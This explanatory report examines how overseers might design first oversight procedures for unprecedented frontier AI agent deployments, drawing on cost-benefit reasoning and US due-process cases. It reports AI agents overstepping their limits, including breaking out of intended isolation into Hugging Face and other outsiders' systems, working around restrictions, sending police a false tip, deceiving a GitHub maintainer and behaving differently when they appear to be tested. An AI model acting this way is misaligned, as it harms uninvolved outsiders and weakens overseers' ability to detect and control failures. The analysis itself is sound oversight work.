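# Designing oversight procedures for frontier AI deployments that have no precedent

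## What an oversight procedure does and what is missing without precedent

An oversight procedure is a series of steps that lets someone other than the decision-maker check a decision and demand changes to it. Hospitals, airlines and drug companies work under such procedures. Regulators added many of the steps after a particular accident, once investigators had worked out why something failed. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now want to use their systems in ways that have no such history. Whoever oversees those companies has to choose the steps before the first accident, without knowing what it will look like.

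Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. General-purpose AI, unlike narrow systems such as spam filters, can perform many kinds of task after learning patterns from large amounts of data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) places the frontier at capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so the set of models that the term covers keeps changing.

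Deployment means putting a model to real use, which may be internal (by the developer's staff), restricted (by selected outsiders) or general (by the public). Internal use counts because a model with access to a company's computers and the internet can do damage before any customer sees it. The overseer is whoever must check a deployment and can demand changes to it, whether a regulator, a board, a safety committee or an outsider under contract.

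Laws and standards often confuse oversight with control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that prevent a failure before or while a system runs. They use "oversight" for after-the-fact or policy-level review that aims to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid the next one. For example, an AI agent acts through software tools with little human supervision, and a filter that stops it from deleting a database is a form of control. A committee that reads the filter's log weekly and orders a stricter setting is doing oversight, but the order works only because there is a filter to adjust.

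### Procedures and safety targets

A procedure sets the steps by which people make and check a decision, while a safety target sets the result, usually as a maximum failure rate, and lets the developer choose how to reach it. Aviation has a well-known target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar target for AI. Regulators would lead a public deliberation on an acceptable failure rate, and standards bodies would turn the agreed figure into technical requirements. According to the paper, no major jurisdiction has begun this work, and current AI standards are almost exclusively "process-based", meaning they prescribe activities but no failure rate.

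The complaint behind this proposal is fair, because a developer can complete every step of a procedure and still release a dangerous system. Manheim and Homewood repeat an earlier warning that human involvement can become an "empty procedural shell". But a target is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. For uses such as emergency response and acute triage, *Bounding the Black Box* itself finds neither a social consensus on acceptable failure rates nor an accident record from which to derive them. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantified safety thresholds.

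On the first day of a new deployment, an overseer can verify that the developer took a required step, but nobody can yet verify that the system fails less than once in a million runs. Oversight therefore starts with a procedure, and a good procedure will also collect data that could later be used to set a target for the failure rate.

### A case to work with

In a hypothetical case with illustrative figures, a developer wants a new agent model to work unattended for several days at a time. The model can search the internet, run programs, send messages and fill in forms on other people's websites. The developer expects about 1,000 runs a week, where a run is one task from instruction to finished result. The overseer has no record of such use. If the average run lasts three days, about 430 runs are in progress at any moment, and few institutions could assign a person to watch each one.

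Similar products are already on the market. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* describes agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, which pursue a user's goals across several applications with little supervision. Users can set rules for when an agent must ask permission, and tasks such as changing a password or permanently deleting data need the user's explicit consent. The launch makes the invented case realistic, but it does not give an overseer elsewhere the missing record, which would have to include how and how often such agents fail.

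### What experience normally supplies

In an established field, the designer of a procedure already knows roughly how often the activity fails, how it fails, how large the losses are, which checks catch the failures and what those checks cost. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. When a new drug comes up for approval, doctors may fear that it damages the liver. They know what liver damage looks like, which laboratory tests reveal it and what its consequences are, so the open question is how probable damage is at a given dose. Medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make cases countable.

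Insurers combine frequency and size in a simple model, which Carpenter and colleagues take as their starting point. If N failures occur in a period and the losses from them are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

When the number of failures has no bearing on their size, the average total is the average number of failures multiplied by the average loss. Deciding on a check takes two more quantities. Write p for the probability that a run fails, L for the average loss from a failure, c for the share of failures that the check catches in time, and k for the cost of the check per run. On average the check pays for itself when

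p × c × L > k

In the agent case, suppose that a failure costs $200,000 on average, and that a monitoring system catches half of the failures and costs $20 a run. The monitor breaks even if one run in 5,000 fails. If one run in 1,000 fails, or about one failure a week, it prevents an average of $100 in losses per run. If one run in 100,000 fails, or about one failure every two years, it prevents only $1 per run. An overseer with no record cannot tell which of these rates is closer to the real one, and so cannot tell whether the monitor is worth $20 a run.

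The formula has no term for the type of failure, but c is meaningless unless the type is specified, because a check's catch rate always applies to a particular type. The formula also gives too little weight to very large losses, since an average treats one ruinous event the same as a thousand small ones with the same total loss. It also assumes that someone can put a value on L.

### What a new deployment lacks

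For the unattended agent, the largest gap is in knowing how it will fail. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about frontier AI is worse, because nobody can list all the possible events. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers and found almost no process for identifying new kinds of risk. None of the twelve published a probability or severity score for the risks it did name. Developers may hold such estimates privately, and an overseer can ask for them.

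Frequency is hardly better known. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that benchmark results, meaning scores on standard sets of test tasks, are widely recognized as insufficient for modelling risk. Incident records often show that something happened but give no detail on the tools or capabilities that the AI system displayed. They also don't count the runs that went well, so they can't be used alone to calculate how often incidents occur. Some losses, such as a day's outage at a small firm, have a familiar price, but others have none.

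The overseer also cannot assume that familiar checks will work. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they link it to understanding the system. Tests of AI models can mislead because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by the non-profit laboratory Transluce. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model appeared to be dealing with. When that person seemed to work at an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer reveals such recognition, which makes it harder for an assessor to spot.

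An overseer can learn the burden of checks soonest, since the developer can measure it by trying a monitor on a few tasks. But some of the burden appears only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company's first safeguards for a long-running model were deliberately conservative and that the company kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

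Expert judgment can partly make up for missing precedent, as it does in nuclear safety and the study of terrorism. Carpenter and colleagues propose organising it by having one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and losses of each. Their model is a 2024 exercise under the United States' terrorism insurance programme, which required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the hour and the wind. Such an exercise can lengthen the list of possible failures and put them in a rough order. Its probabilities remain opinions until somebody can compare them with real runs, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method cannot eliminate the deeper ambiguity.

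### Why earlier models are a weak guide

The developer in the agent case will probably answer that the logs of its earlier models are a record. These logs are poor evidence of how the new deployment will behave, but they are worth having because any failure in them belongs on the list of things to test.

Capabilities have moved too fast for earlier logs to serve as precedent. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The two measures differ, and OpenAI was judging its own product, so they can't be combined into a growth rate. Still, they suggest how quickly a log goes stale,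 since an agent that stops in its second hour never reaches the situations its successor will meet on the second day.

Giving a model tools changes how it behaves as well as what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots. A model's safe behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with a browser and a set of passwords.

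The closest real parallel to the agent case provides direct evidence about longer unattended work. In July 2026 OpenAI described limited internal use of a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company observed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access. Part of the difficulty was that a long series of individually acceptable steps can end in a result that nobody would have approved. This is the company's own account. Its report that the old tests failed is an admission, and so is easier to believe than its assurance, after only several weeks, that no serious circumvention of the safeguards had followed.

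Replacing models creates another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. They give the example of rules that base a model's duties on the computing power used to train it. Developers can now raise a model's capabilities by spending more computing power while it is in use, which a training threshold doesn't measure. If the developer in the agent case replaces its model every three months (again an illustrative figure), each version will have completed about 13,000 runs when the next one arrives, and the overseer will have to decide how much of the old record still applies.

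### Fixed steps, flexible duties and the order of decisions

Ordinary risk management proceeds through planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows these steps for frontier AI and notes that most AI-specific standards predate it and were written for narrow systems. The middle steps require estimates of likelihood and consequence, and nobody has good ones for the unattended agent. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Narayanan and colleagues recommend early steps that keep later decisions open, such as investing in what several rival proposals all depend on.

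An overseer who decides to act can write duties in two forms. A procedural floor is a short, fixed list of steps that the developer must take in every case, whatever else it does, such as "No run starts until a named person has tried the stop control and seen it work." A flexible standard requires procedures good enough for the case but leaves the steps to judgment, such as "The developer must watch each run as closely as its risks warrant." An overseer can usually check a log to see whether somebody tried the stop control. Judging whether the developer watched a run closely enough is harder, because a run that only reads public web pages may need little monitoring, while one that moves money may need a great deal. One procedure can contain both kinds of duty, and the balance between them depends largely on how much harm errors would do and how much effort case-by-case judgments would take.

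In the agent case the overseer has these decisions to make, in this order:

1. Whose interests can the runs affect, and with which of those interests does the overseer have little experience?
2. Which duties should be fixed steps, and which should the overseer leave to judgment?
3. What exactly goes into the floor, in words plain enough that two readers would agree on whether the developer complied?
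4. Who from outside the developer will examine the runs, and what may they see and publish?
5. How many runs may the developer start with, and what must the results look like before that number grows?
6. Which dates, events or counts will oblige the overseer to reconsider the procedure?

Each answer informs the next. If the overseer drafts the floor before listing the interests, the floor will protect only those the drafters happened to think of. Outside assessors, including any who work inside the company, can check compliance with a step only after it has been written down. The overseer can refuse permission at any point, or grant it for fewer runs or weaker tools than the developer wanted. The overseer will act on the sixth decision last, once it has gained experience, but should put that decision in writing before the first run, while the developer still needs permission to begin.

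## Listing the interests and finding the unfamiliar one

An interest is something a person or organisation stands to gain or lose from a decision. Whoever lists the interests in a new deployment tends to think first of the developer and its customers, because they are asking for permission. In the agent case, the overseer can find more interests by going through the agent's tools one at a time and asking whom each one reaches. Searches reach website operators, and messages reach whoever opens them. A form filled in on a stranger's website makes work for someone in that stranger's office. Programs run on someone's computers, which connect to other people's computers. Most of the people identified this way have no contract with the developer and don't know the agent exists.

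The overseer then asks how large each interest is, how the deployment could harm it and who speaks for it. The answers should come from experience, with an admission where there is none, since a guess on an official list soon passes for knowledge. For the unattended agent, a first list might look like this:

| Interest | What the overseer knows of its size | Ways of being harmed | Who speaks for it |
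|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A good deal, from accounts and contracts | Delay, lawsuits, lost reputation | Its managers and lawyers |
| Users | A fair amount, from prices, refunds and complaints | Bad work, lost files, leaked data | Users themselves, consumer agencies |
| The public | Little, because gains and losses spread thinly | More fraud, less reliable online services | Elected officials |
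| National security | Little, because much of it is secret | Attacks on government systems, help to hostile states | Security agencies |
| Outsiders who agreed to nothing | Almost nothing | Unclear before the first incidents | Often nobody |

Gains belong on the list as well as losses. If the overseer refuses permission, the developer loses revenue and users must do days of work that the agent would have saved them. Both will point this out without being asked. Developers have every reason to track such sums. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a single incident was costing OpenAI millions while the company prepared to go public.

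The overseer may know as little about national security as about outsiders, but it can ask defence and intelligence agencies about national security. They have long experience of attacks on government systems, even if they will share only part of it. It is harder to find someone to ask about outsiders. Unlike the public at large, they are particular people and firms whose systems, data or time the agent uses without asking. They have no association or common regulator, and until 2026 hardly anyone had a record of what an AI agent might do to them. Theirs is the unfamiliar interest in the agent case, meaning that the institution has little experience of its size or the ways it can be harmed.

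### How AI agents reached outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the core of the attack to 8 July and its height to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that the agents were its own, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

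Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached partner or customer data. Its staff still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The incident also involved outsiders who were less visible at first, as OpenAI (2026) later found that its models had used four accounts on four other services.

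OpenAI had meant the test to run in isolation, so it had left off the safeguards it applies to its public products. Isolation was therefore the main protection for everybody outside the company. The backup was a monitoring system, which Forlini reports failed to alert the researchers running the test. Judging by the dates, no one at OpenAI seems to have had the job of watching for harm to outsiders or warning them. The test plan covered OpenAI's interest in measuring what its models could do, but OpenAI seems to have assumed that the test could not reach outsiders, so the plan included no step for their interests.

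Other developers had made the same assumption. In the table below, the dates for WorkOS, a software company, come from Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a report on the company's security bulletin. All other dates come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Outsider | When agents reached it | When the public learned of it | Who found it or made it public |
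|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies (Google's model) | May | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Library and Archives Canada (failed attempts, developer unconfirmed) | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Transluce |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's model) | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Philadelphia police website (Anthropic's model) | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |
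| WorkOS (an independent researcher's agent) | 25–30 October | 2 November | WorkOS |

WorkOS and Hugging Face noticed the intrusions themselves, and the public knew about both within about a week. In the other cases, the public found out after two and a half to four months. An overseer who relies on developers to report harm done to outsiders should expect to hear late, while well-equipped victims may report it much sooner.

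Few outsiders are well equipped to deal with AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. A dormant wiki for German software developers had received about 20 edits in ten years before agents left roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. Outside researchers reconstructed the episode, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed what happened.

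These cases supply the entries that the first table left blank for outsiders, and a security team would not have listed some of them. Anthropic's model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, but a more plausible tip might have wasted a detective's day or misled a family. Another Anthropic model tried to deceive a human maintainer on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, during a test that was supposed to target a simulated network. Anthropic found it very difficult to get the model to abandon the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. On a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, agents exposed one person's access key for a crime-data service. That person may have had no dealings with the university or the developer.

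The size of the interest is still unclear. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September and expected to notify more. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) puts the data under review at roughly 50 petabytes. California's attorney general has counted 80 incidents in a lawsuit against the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One count is of organisations and the other is of incidents, and neither comes with a sum of money or the number of runs that harmed no one. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI said it was ordering its review by the type and severity of the impact on third parties. Listing an interest this way is sensible, but it would have been more useful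 to do so before the test.

These incidents show how outsiders can be harmed, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the new agent will fail. They happened in tests and training runs, often with safeguards switched off, and a developer may argue that a finished product would behave better. Google, Meta and Anthropic also traced their cases of hacking to misconfigured test environments, whereas OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions. The same harms still belong on the list for the invented case, where the agent will have the internet access that the tests were supposed to lack.

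Outsiders now have some representation, though mostly after the event. Fifteen American states have demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But as Fortune noted, it is unclear whether the law they would apply should treat an agent as an extension of the company or as an entity in its own right. Official records can also omit smaller victims. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated labels. Its *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) lists only "Business" under affected stakeholders, which leaves out the users who had to replace their tokens.

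### The possible interests of AI systems

The agent's own welfare may be a second unfamiliar interest. If an AI system can have experiences that go well or badly for it, then how people use it matters for the system's own sake. The overseer knows that outsiders have an interest, though not how large it is, but can't be sure that an AI system has one at all. No accepted test can show whether it does, and a model's own statements are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its developer then shaped how it talks about itself.

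*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers acknowledge the question of AI welfare, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies in case the signs appear. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, should decide which precautions are proportionate when a being might be able to feel. In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and that November it committed to preserving its publicly released models and interviewing each one before retiring it.

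These steps take few resources, and none requires an answer to the underlying question. They also leave people free to monitor and stop a model, so the overseer in the agent case could ask for similar steps without weakening the protection of outsiders.

### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

After listing the interests, the overseer has to decide how much procedure each deserves. American courts face a similar question under the Constitution's due process guarantee, which forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without fair procedure. A private developer has no such duty to a website owner, but an overseer can use the courts' reasoning.

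The leading case began with George Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency decided, on the strength of a questionnaire and medical reports, that he was no longer disabled, and the federal government stopped his payments. He was entitled to a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. Eldridge argued that he should have had the hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. Writing for the majority, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, named three factors that a court should generally consider:

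- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that those safeguards would require.

On the private interest, Powell reasoned that disabled workers would usually suffer less from a wrongful cut than people on welfare, whose benefits depended on financial need. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments. Powell conceded that a disabled worker might wait more than a year for a decision. Justice William Brennan's dissent called the majority's view of the hardship speculative and noted that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

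The two sides disputed the risk of error even in a programme with millions of beneficiaries and years of records. One side said that officials reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants took to the later stages of appeal. The other counted reversals against all decisions to end or deny benefits, left out those that officials had corrected quickly, and got 3.3%. Both figures could be accurate because they have different denominators. Powell gave neither much weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong when officials made it.

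He wrote that no one could predict how many more people would request hearings if they were held earlier. The parties' cost estimates varied widely, so he relied on the Court's experience that giving procedures constitutional status is expensive.

The Court thus had no firm numbers for any of its three factors and decided by comparison with cases it knew. An overseer facing the first unattended agent has no such cases to compare. Powell also wrote that typical cases, rather than rare exceptions, should shape procedure. That is reasonable for benefit decisions, where the worst single mistake harms one household, but risky for agents, because a single run can do more damage than all the others together.

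### Turning the factors into a formula

Powell observed that the cost of an additional safeguard may at some point outweigh its benefit. Richard Posner, a judge and the best-known exponent of the economic analysis of law, read the test as a comparison of costs and benefits. Write p₀ for the chance of a harmful error without the safeguard, p₁ for the chance with it and C for the cost of the safeguard, with L again standing for the loss. The rule is to add the safeguard if

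(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

This is the break-even condition for the $20 monitor, applied to a whole deployment instead of a single run. The monitor example took the average loss as given, but that assumption is no longer safe once the list of interests includes outsiders.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the overseer is considering a check that costs $2 million and halves the chance of a serious harm to outsiders during the agent's first year. Advisers put that chance somewhere between 1% and 10%. They put the loss anywhere between $10 million, for a few intrusions and the clean-up, and $1 billion, for something like the failure of a service on which many firms depend. Halving the chance lowers it by between 0.5 and 5 percentage points. The benefit of the check is then:

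| | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 1% | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Chance of 10% | $500,000 | $50 million |

The benefit could be anywhere from a fortieth of the cost to 25 times the cost, so weighing one against the other gives no answer, and more precise arithmetic won't help. An overseer who picks the middle of each range will get a definite figure, but that figure depends on the choice of ranges, and the developer's consultant could choose others.

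### Mashaw's criticism and the replies

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, published the best-known criticism of the judgment that same year, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). He objected that the Court had treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. People also value a hearing because it treats them with dignity, treats them like others in their position, or follows a form that their community has long regarded as fair. He also thought the Court's weighing of costs and benefits was too narrow, since it ignored how demoralising it is for a claimant when officials grant a benefit, withdraw it and perhaps grant it again. But a wider calculation would raise questions that nobody can answer, such as how much social value there is in paying people until they have had a hearing, which no existing technique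 can measure.

The teacher with the chemistry wiki illustrates Mashaw's point. She may have lost almost no money, but she might still want to know who wrote on her site and to have a say before it happens again. The formula gives no weight to either wish unless someone assigns it a value.

Defenders of balancing can reply that L can include indignity and anxiety as well as lost money, so the formula covers whatever Mashaw wants to protect. This answers his complaint about narrowness, but it also makes L harder to estimate, which strengthens his complaint about questions without answers.

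Lawson, Ferguson and Montero argued instead, in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!* (2005), that the three factors began as a way of organising arguments about fairness, and that later readers mistook them for a test that yields results. The judgment partly supports them. Powell wrote that financial cost alone is not controlling, and he did no arithmetic. The official summary, reproduced in Legal Aid History's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, describes the burden of earlier hearings as "out of proportion to any countervailing benefits", but no figure supports the phrase. Powell also took it as settled that a person must have some form of hearing before finally losing property. The Court weighed how elaborate the hearing before the cut-off had to be, but it did not weigh that minimum requirement.

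Values such as dignity don't determine how much procedure is needed either. If each of the agent's 1,000 weekly runs visits 200 websites (an illustrative figure), a duty to ask every owner's permission would produce 200,000 requests a week, and answering them might annoy owners more than the visits do. An overseer therefore can't avoid some weighing of burdens. Mashaw's strongest point is the one about unanswerable questions, and it applies even more to the agent than to disability benefits, where the Court at least knew what kind of mistake it was trying to prevent. The three factors are most useful to an overseer as headings for recording what it knows and what it doesn't.

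### What the overseer can decide with a term missing

An overseer who cannot estimate L can use the formula to calculate how large the loss would have to be for the check to break even. The $2 million check halves the probability of harm, so it breaks even at a loss of $40 million if that probability starts at 10%, and at $400 million if it starts at 1%. If the worst plausible harm to outsiders is below $40 million, the check isn't worth its price at any probability in the advisers' range. Above $400 million, it is worth its price throughout that range, so the probability affects the decision only when the harm falls between the two figures. Instead of asking its advisers for a precise loss, the overseer can ask the easier question of whether the agent could plausibly do harm on the scale of $400 million, and by what route.

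Comparing two checks is easier still when both guard against the same harm. Suppose a rival check costs $500,000 and prevents a third of the harms, while the $2 million check prevents half. The $500,000 check prevents more than twice as much harm per dollar, whatever the chance and the loss are, because both quantities cancel out of the comparison. An overseer who can afford only one kind of check and can apply it to several similar deployments should begin with the cheaper one. Whether to buy the more expensive check for a single deployment still depends on L.

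Some steps are cheap enough to be worth taking even if the probability and size of the loss are both at the low end of their ranges. A 1% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000, so a step that prevents one in ten such losses is worth at least $10,000. Publishing an address where outsiders can report trouble, and naming a person to read the reports, might well cost less than that. Hugging Face noticed an intruder days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Labeling the agents' traffic with such an address might have eliminated that delay.

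The overseer can also reduce the possible loss directly instead of estimating it, by keeping the agent away from payment systems and from sites that emergency services depend on, or by limiting how many runs may go on at once. These limits reduce the largest possible L even though nobody can measure L itself, and they cost the developer a measurable amount of business. They work best against harms that money can't undo. Powell could rely on back pay to repair most wrongful cuts, but nobody can recall a customer record after someone has copied it.

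Finally, the overseer can decide who bears a loss before anyone knows its size. If the developer must compensate outsiders, it has a reason to investigate L, and it has better information than the overseer. This works only up to the sum that the developer or its insurer could pay, and only for outsiders who find out that an agent harmed them and whose agent it was.

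## How courts set first procedures for unfamiliar interests

American courts have several times had to decide what procedure the government owes people whose interests the law has only just begun to protect. They couldn't wait for data, because someone had already lost a welfare payment or gone back to prison. Four Supreme Court decisions between 1970 and 2004 each set out a first list of procedural steps. The lists differ, mostly because the judges thought some steps would do more harm in some settings than in others.

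### Welfare payments

For most of the twentieth century, American law treated welfare as a favour that the government could withdraw. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held instead that welfare payments are a kind of property and that a recipient must have a hearing before they stop. Twenty New York City residents had challenged the loss of their benefits, although the city already reviewed each case before stopping payment and offered a hearing afterwards. The vote was five to three, according to Ballotpedia's *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

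The judges had some experience of such hearings, but not on the scale they were about to order. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) traces the hearings to the Social Security Act of 1935, which made states offer one to families refused aid for a dependent child. Hardly anyone asked for one, and in 1964, when about 500,000 people in New York City received welfare, there were 15 appeals. Then welfare rights organisers began using hearings as a tactic, and New York State held 4,233 of them in 1967.

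Under *Goldberg*, the agency must give notice with detailed reasons. The recipient must be able to confront adverse witnesses, present arguments and evidence orally, and bring a lawyer. An impartial person must then decide and state the reasons and the evidence behind the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court did not require a full trial, a lawyer at public expense or a formal written opinion.

The hearing had to come before benefits stopped because a family cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while it waited. The judges also reasoned that someone looking for food would struggle to argue with a welfare office. They required an oral hearing because many recipients could not have made their case well in writing.

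### Parole

Iowa released a man named Morrissey on parole in 1968, partway through a sentence for passing bad cheques. Seven months later his parole officer had him arrested, and within a week the parole board sent him back to prison based on the officer's written report. The report accused him of buying a car and obtaining credit under a false name, among other things. Morrissey said he had received no hearing.

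By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), parole had grown over about sixty years into an established part of the prison system. The Court had an estimate that 35% to 45% of parolees returned to prison, but it knew much less about how often parole boards made mistakes. Morrissey's side claimed that Iowa's board had reversed only one of its latest 540 revocations after a hearing, and the Court noted that this might mean the hearings were not objective. But a board that was nearly always right would also reverse few revocations, and one board member recalled that all but three of the parolees returned over several years had admitted their violations. A reversal rate can't show whether a board is usually right unless someone independent reviews the cases.

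The Court split the procedure into two stages. Soon after the arrest, while witnesses are still available, an impartial officer must hold an informal inquiry near the place of the alleged violation to decide whether there are reasonable grounds for the charge. A full revocation hearing follows, with six minimum requirements: written notice of the alleged violations; disclosure of the evidence; a chance to speak in person and bring witnesses; cross-examination of hostile witnesses, unless the hearing officer finds good cause to refuse it; a neutral decision-making body, whose members need not be judges or lawyers; and a written statement of the evidence and reasons.

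The Court separated past facts from predictions, a distinction that is useful outside parole. Evidence could establish whether Morrissey had bought the car, but whether he should go back to prison was partly a prediction, which the Court left to the board's expertise. The steps were meant to ensure that the prediction at least started from correct facts.

The judges put off deciding whether people at these hearings were entitled to lawyers. A year later, in *Gagnon v. Scarpelli*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the same two hearings to people on probation. It kept the fixed list of procedures but told agencies to decide case by case whether to provide a lawyer. A probationer who denied the violation, or had complicated mitigating reasons, would have a strong claim to one, and an agency that refused had to record why.

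Building an organisation to carry out the list took much longer than writing it. The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Revocation Process* (2007) credits *Morrissey* for the board's specialised hearing staff, which dates from 1980, eight years after the judgment.

### Prison discipline

Prisoners in Nebraska could earn "good time", or days off their sentence for good behaviour, and could lose it for serious misconduct. A lower court had ordered the state to follow the procedures for revoking parole when it took good time away. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to require the full set of those procedures. It thought a prisoner's interest in good time was smaller and less certain than a parolee's interest in staying free, since officials might restore the lost days and the loss might never change the release date.

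The setting mattered more to the judges than the size of the interest. They described prisons as places of constant tension where informers risk reprisals. A prisoner facing discipline would get at least 24 hours' written notice and a written statement of the evidence and reasons. He could call witnesses and present documents only where this would not be unduly hazardous. He had no right to cross-examine witnesses or to have a lawyer, although a prisoner who couldn't read or who faced a complex charge should have help from another inmate or staff.

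The Court required written reasons because it could not see how they would disrupt a prison. They would also protect the prisoner later, when a parole board read his file, and officials who expected others to read their reasons would be more likely to act fairly. The Court let prison officials decide whether to allow cross-examination because the danger was obvious and the benefit uncertain.

The tribunal was the weak point, because the disciplinary committee consisted of three prison officials, including an associate warden as chair. The Court found nothing in the record to show that they were too partial. It also said its list of required procedures was "not graven in stone" and described prison practice as diverse and somewhat experimental, but it set no date for reviewing the list. Two years later, in *Baxter v. Palmigiano*, it rejected lower courts' attempts to add to the list.

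### Citizens held as enemy combatants

In 2001, a local militia in Afghanistan captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen born in Louisiana, and handed him to American forces. The government held him in military prisons in the United States as an "enemy combatant", without charge and for a long time without a lawyer. Its evidence was a short written statement by a Defense Department official who had reviewed the records but had not witnessed the capture.

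In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a long-recognized interest, freedom from imprisonment, in the unfamiliar setting of a conflict with no clear battlefield or foreseeable end. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for four of the nine justices, and two others supported enough of the result to make it binding. She applied the three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The risk of imprisoning the wrong man for years and the burden of calling soldiers back from a war to testify were both serious.

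O'Connor concluded that a citizen in Hamdi's position must receive notice of the factual basis for his classification and a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. Almost all other procedural requirements could be relaxed. The government might rely on hearsay, meaning second-hand reports, and a tribunal might presume the government's evidence correct as long as the prisoner could rebut it. A properly constituted military tribunal might be good enough. Hamdi never had the hearing. The government released him to Saudi Arabia that October, on condition that he give up his citizenship.

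### What the military tribunals did with the minimum

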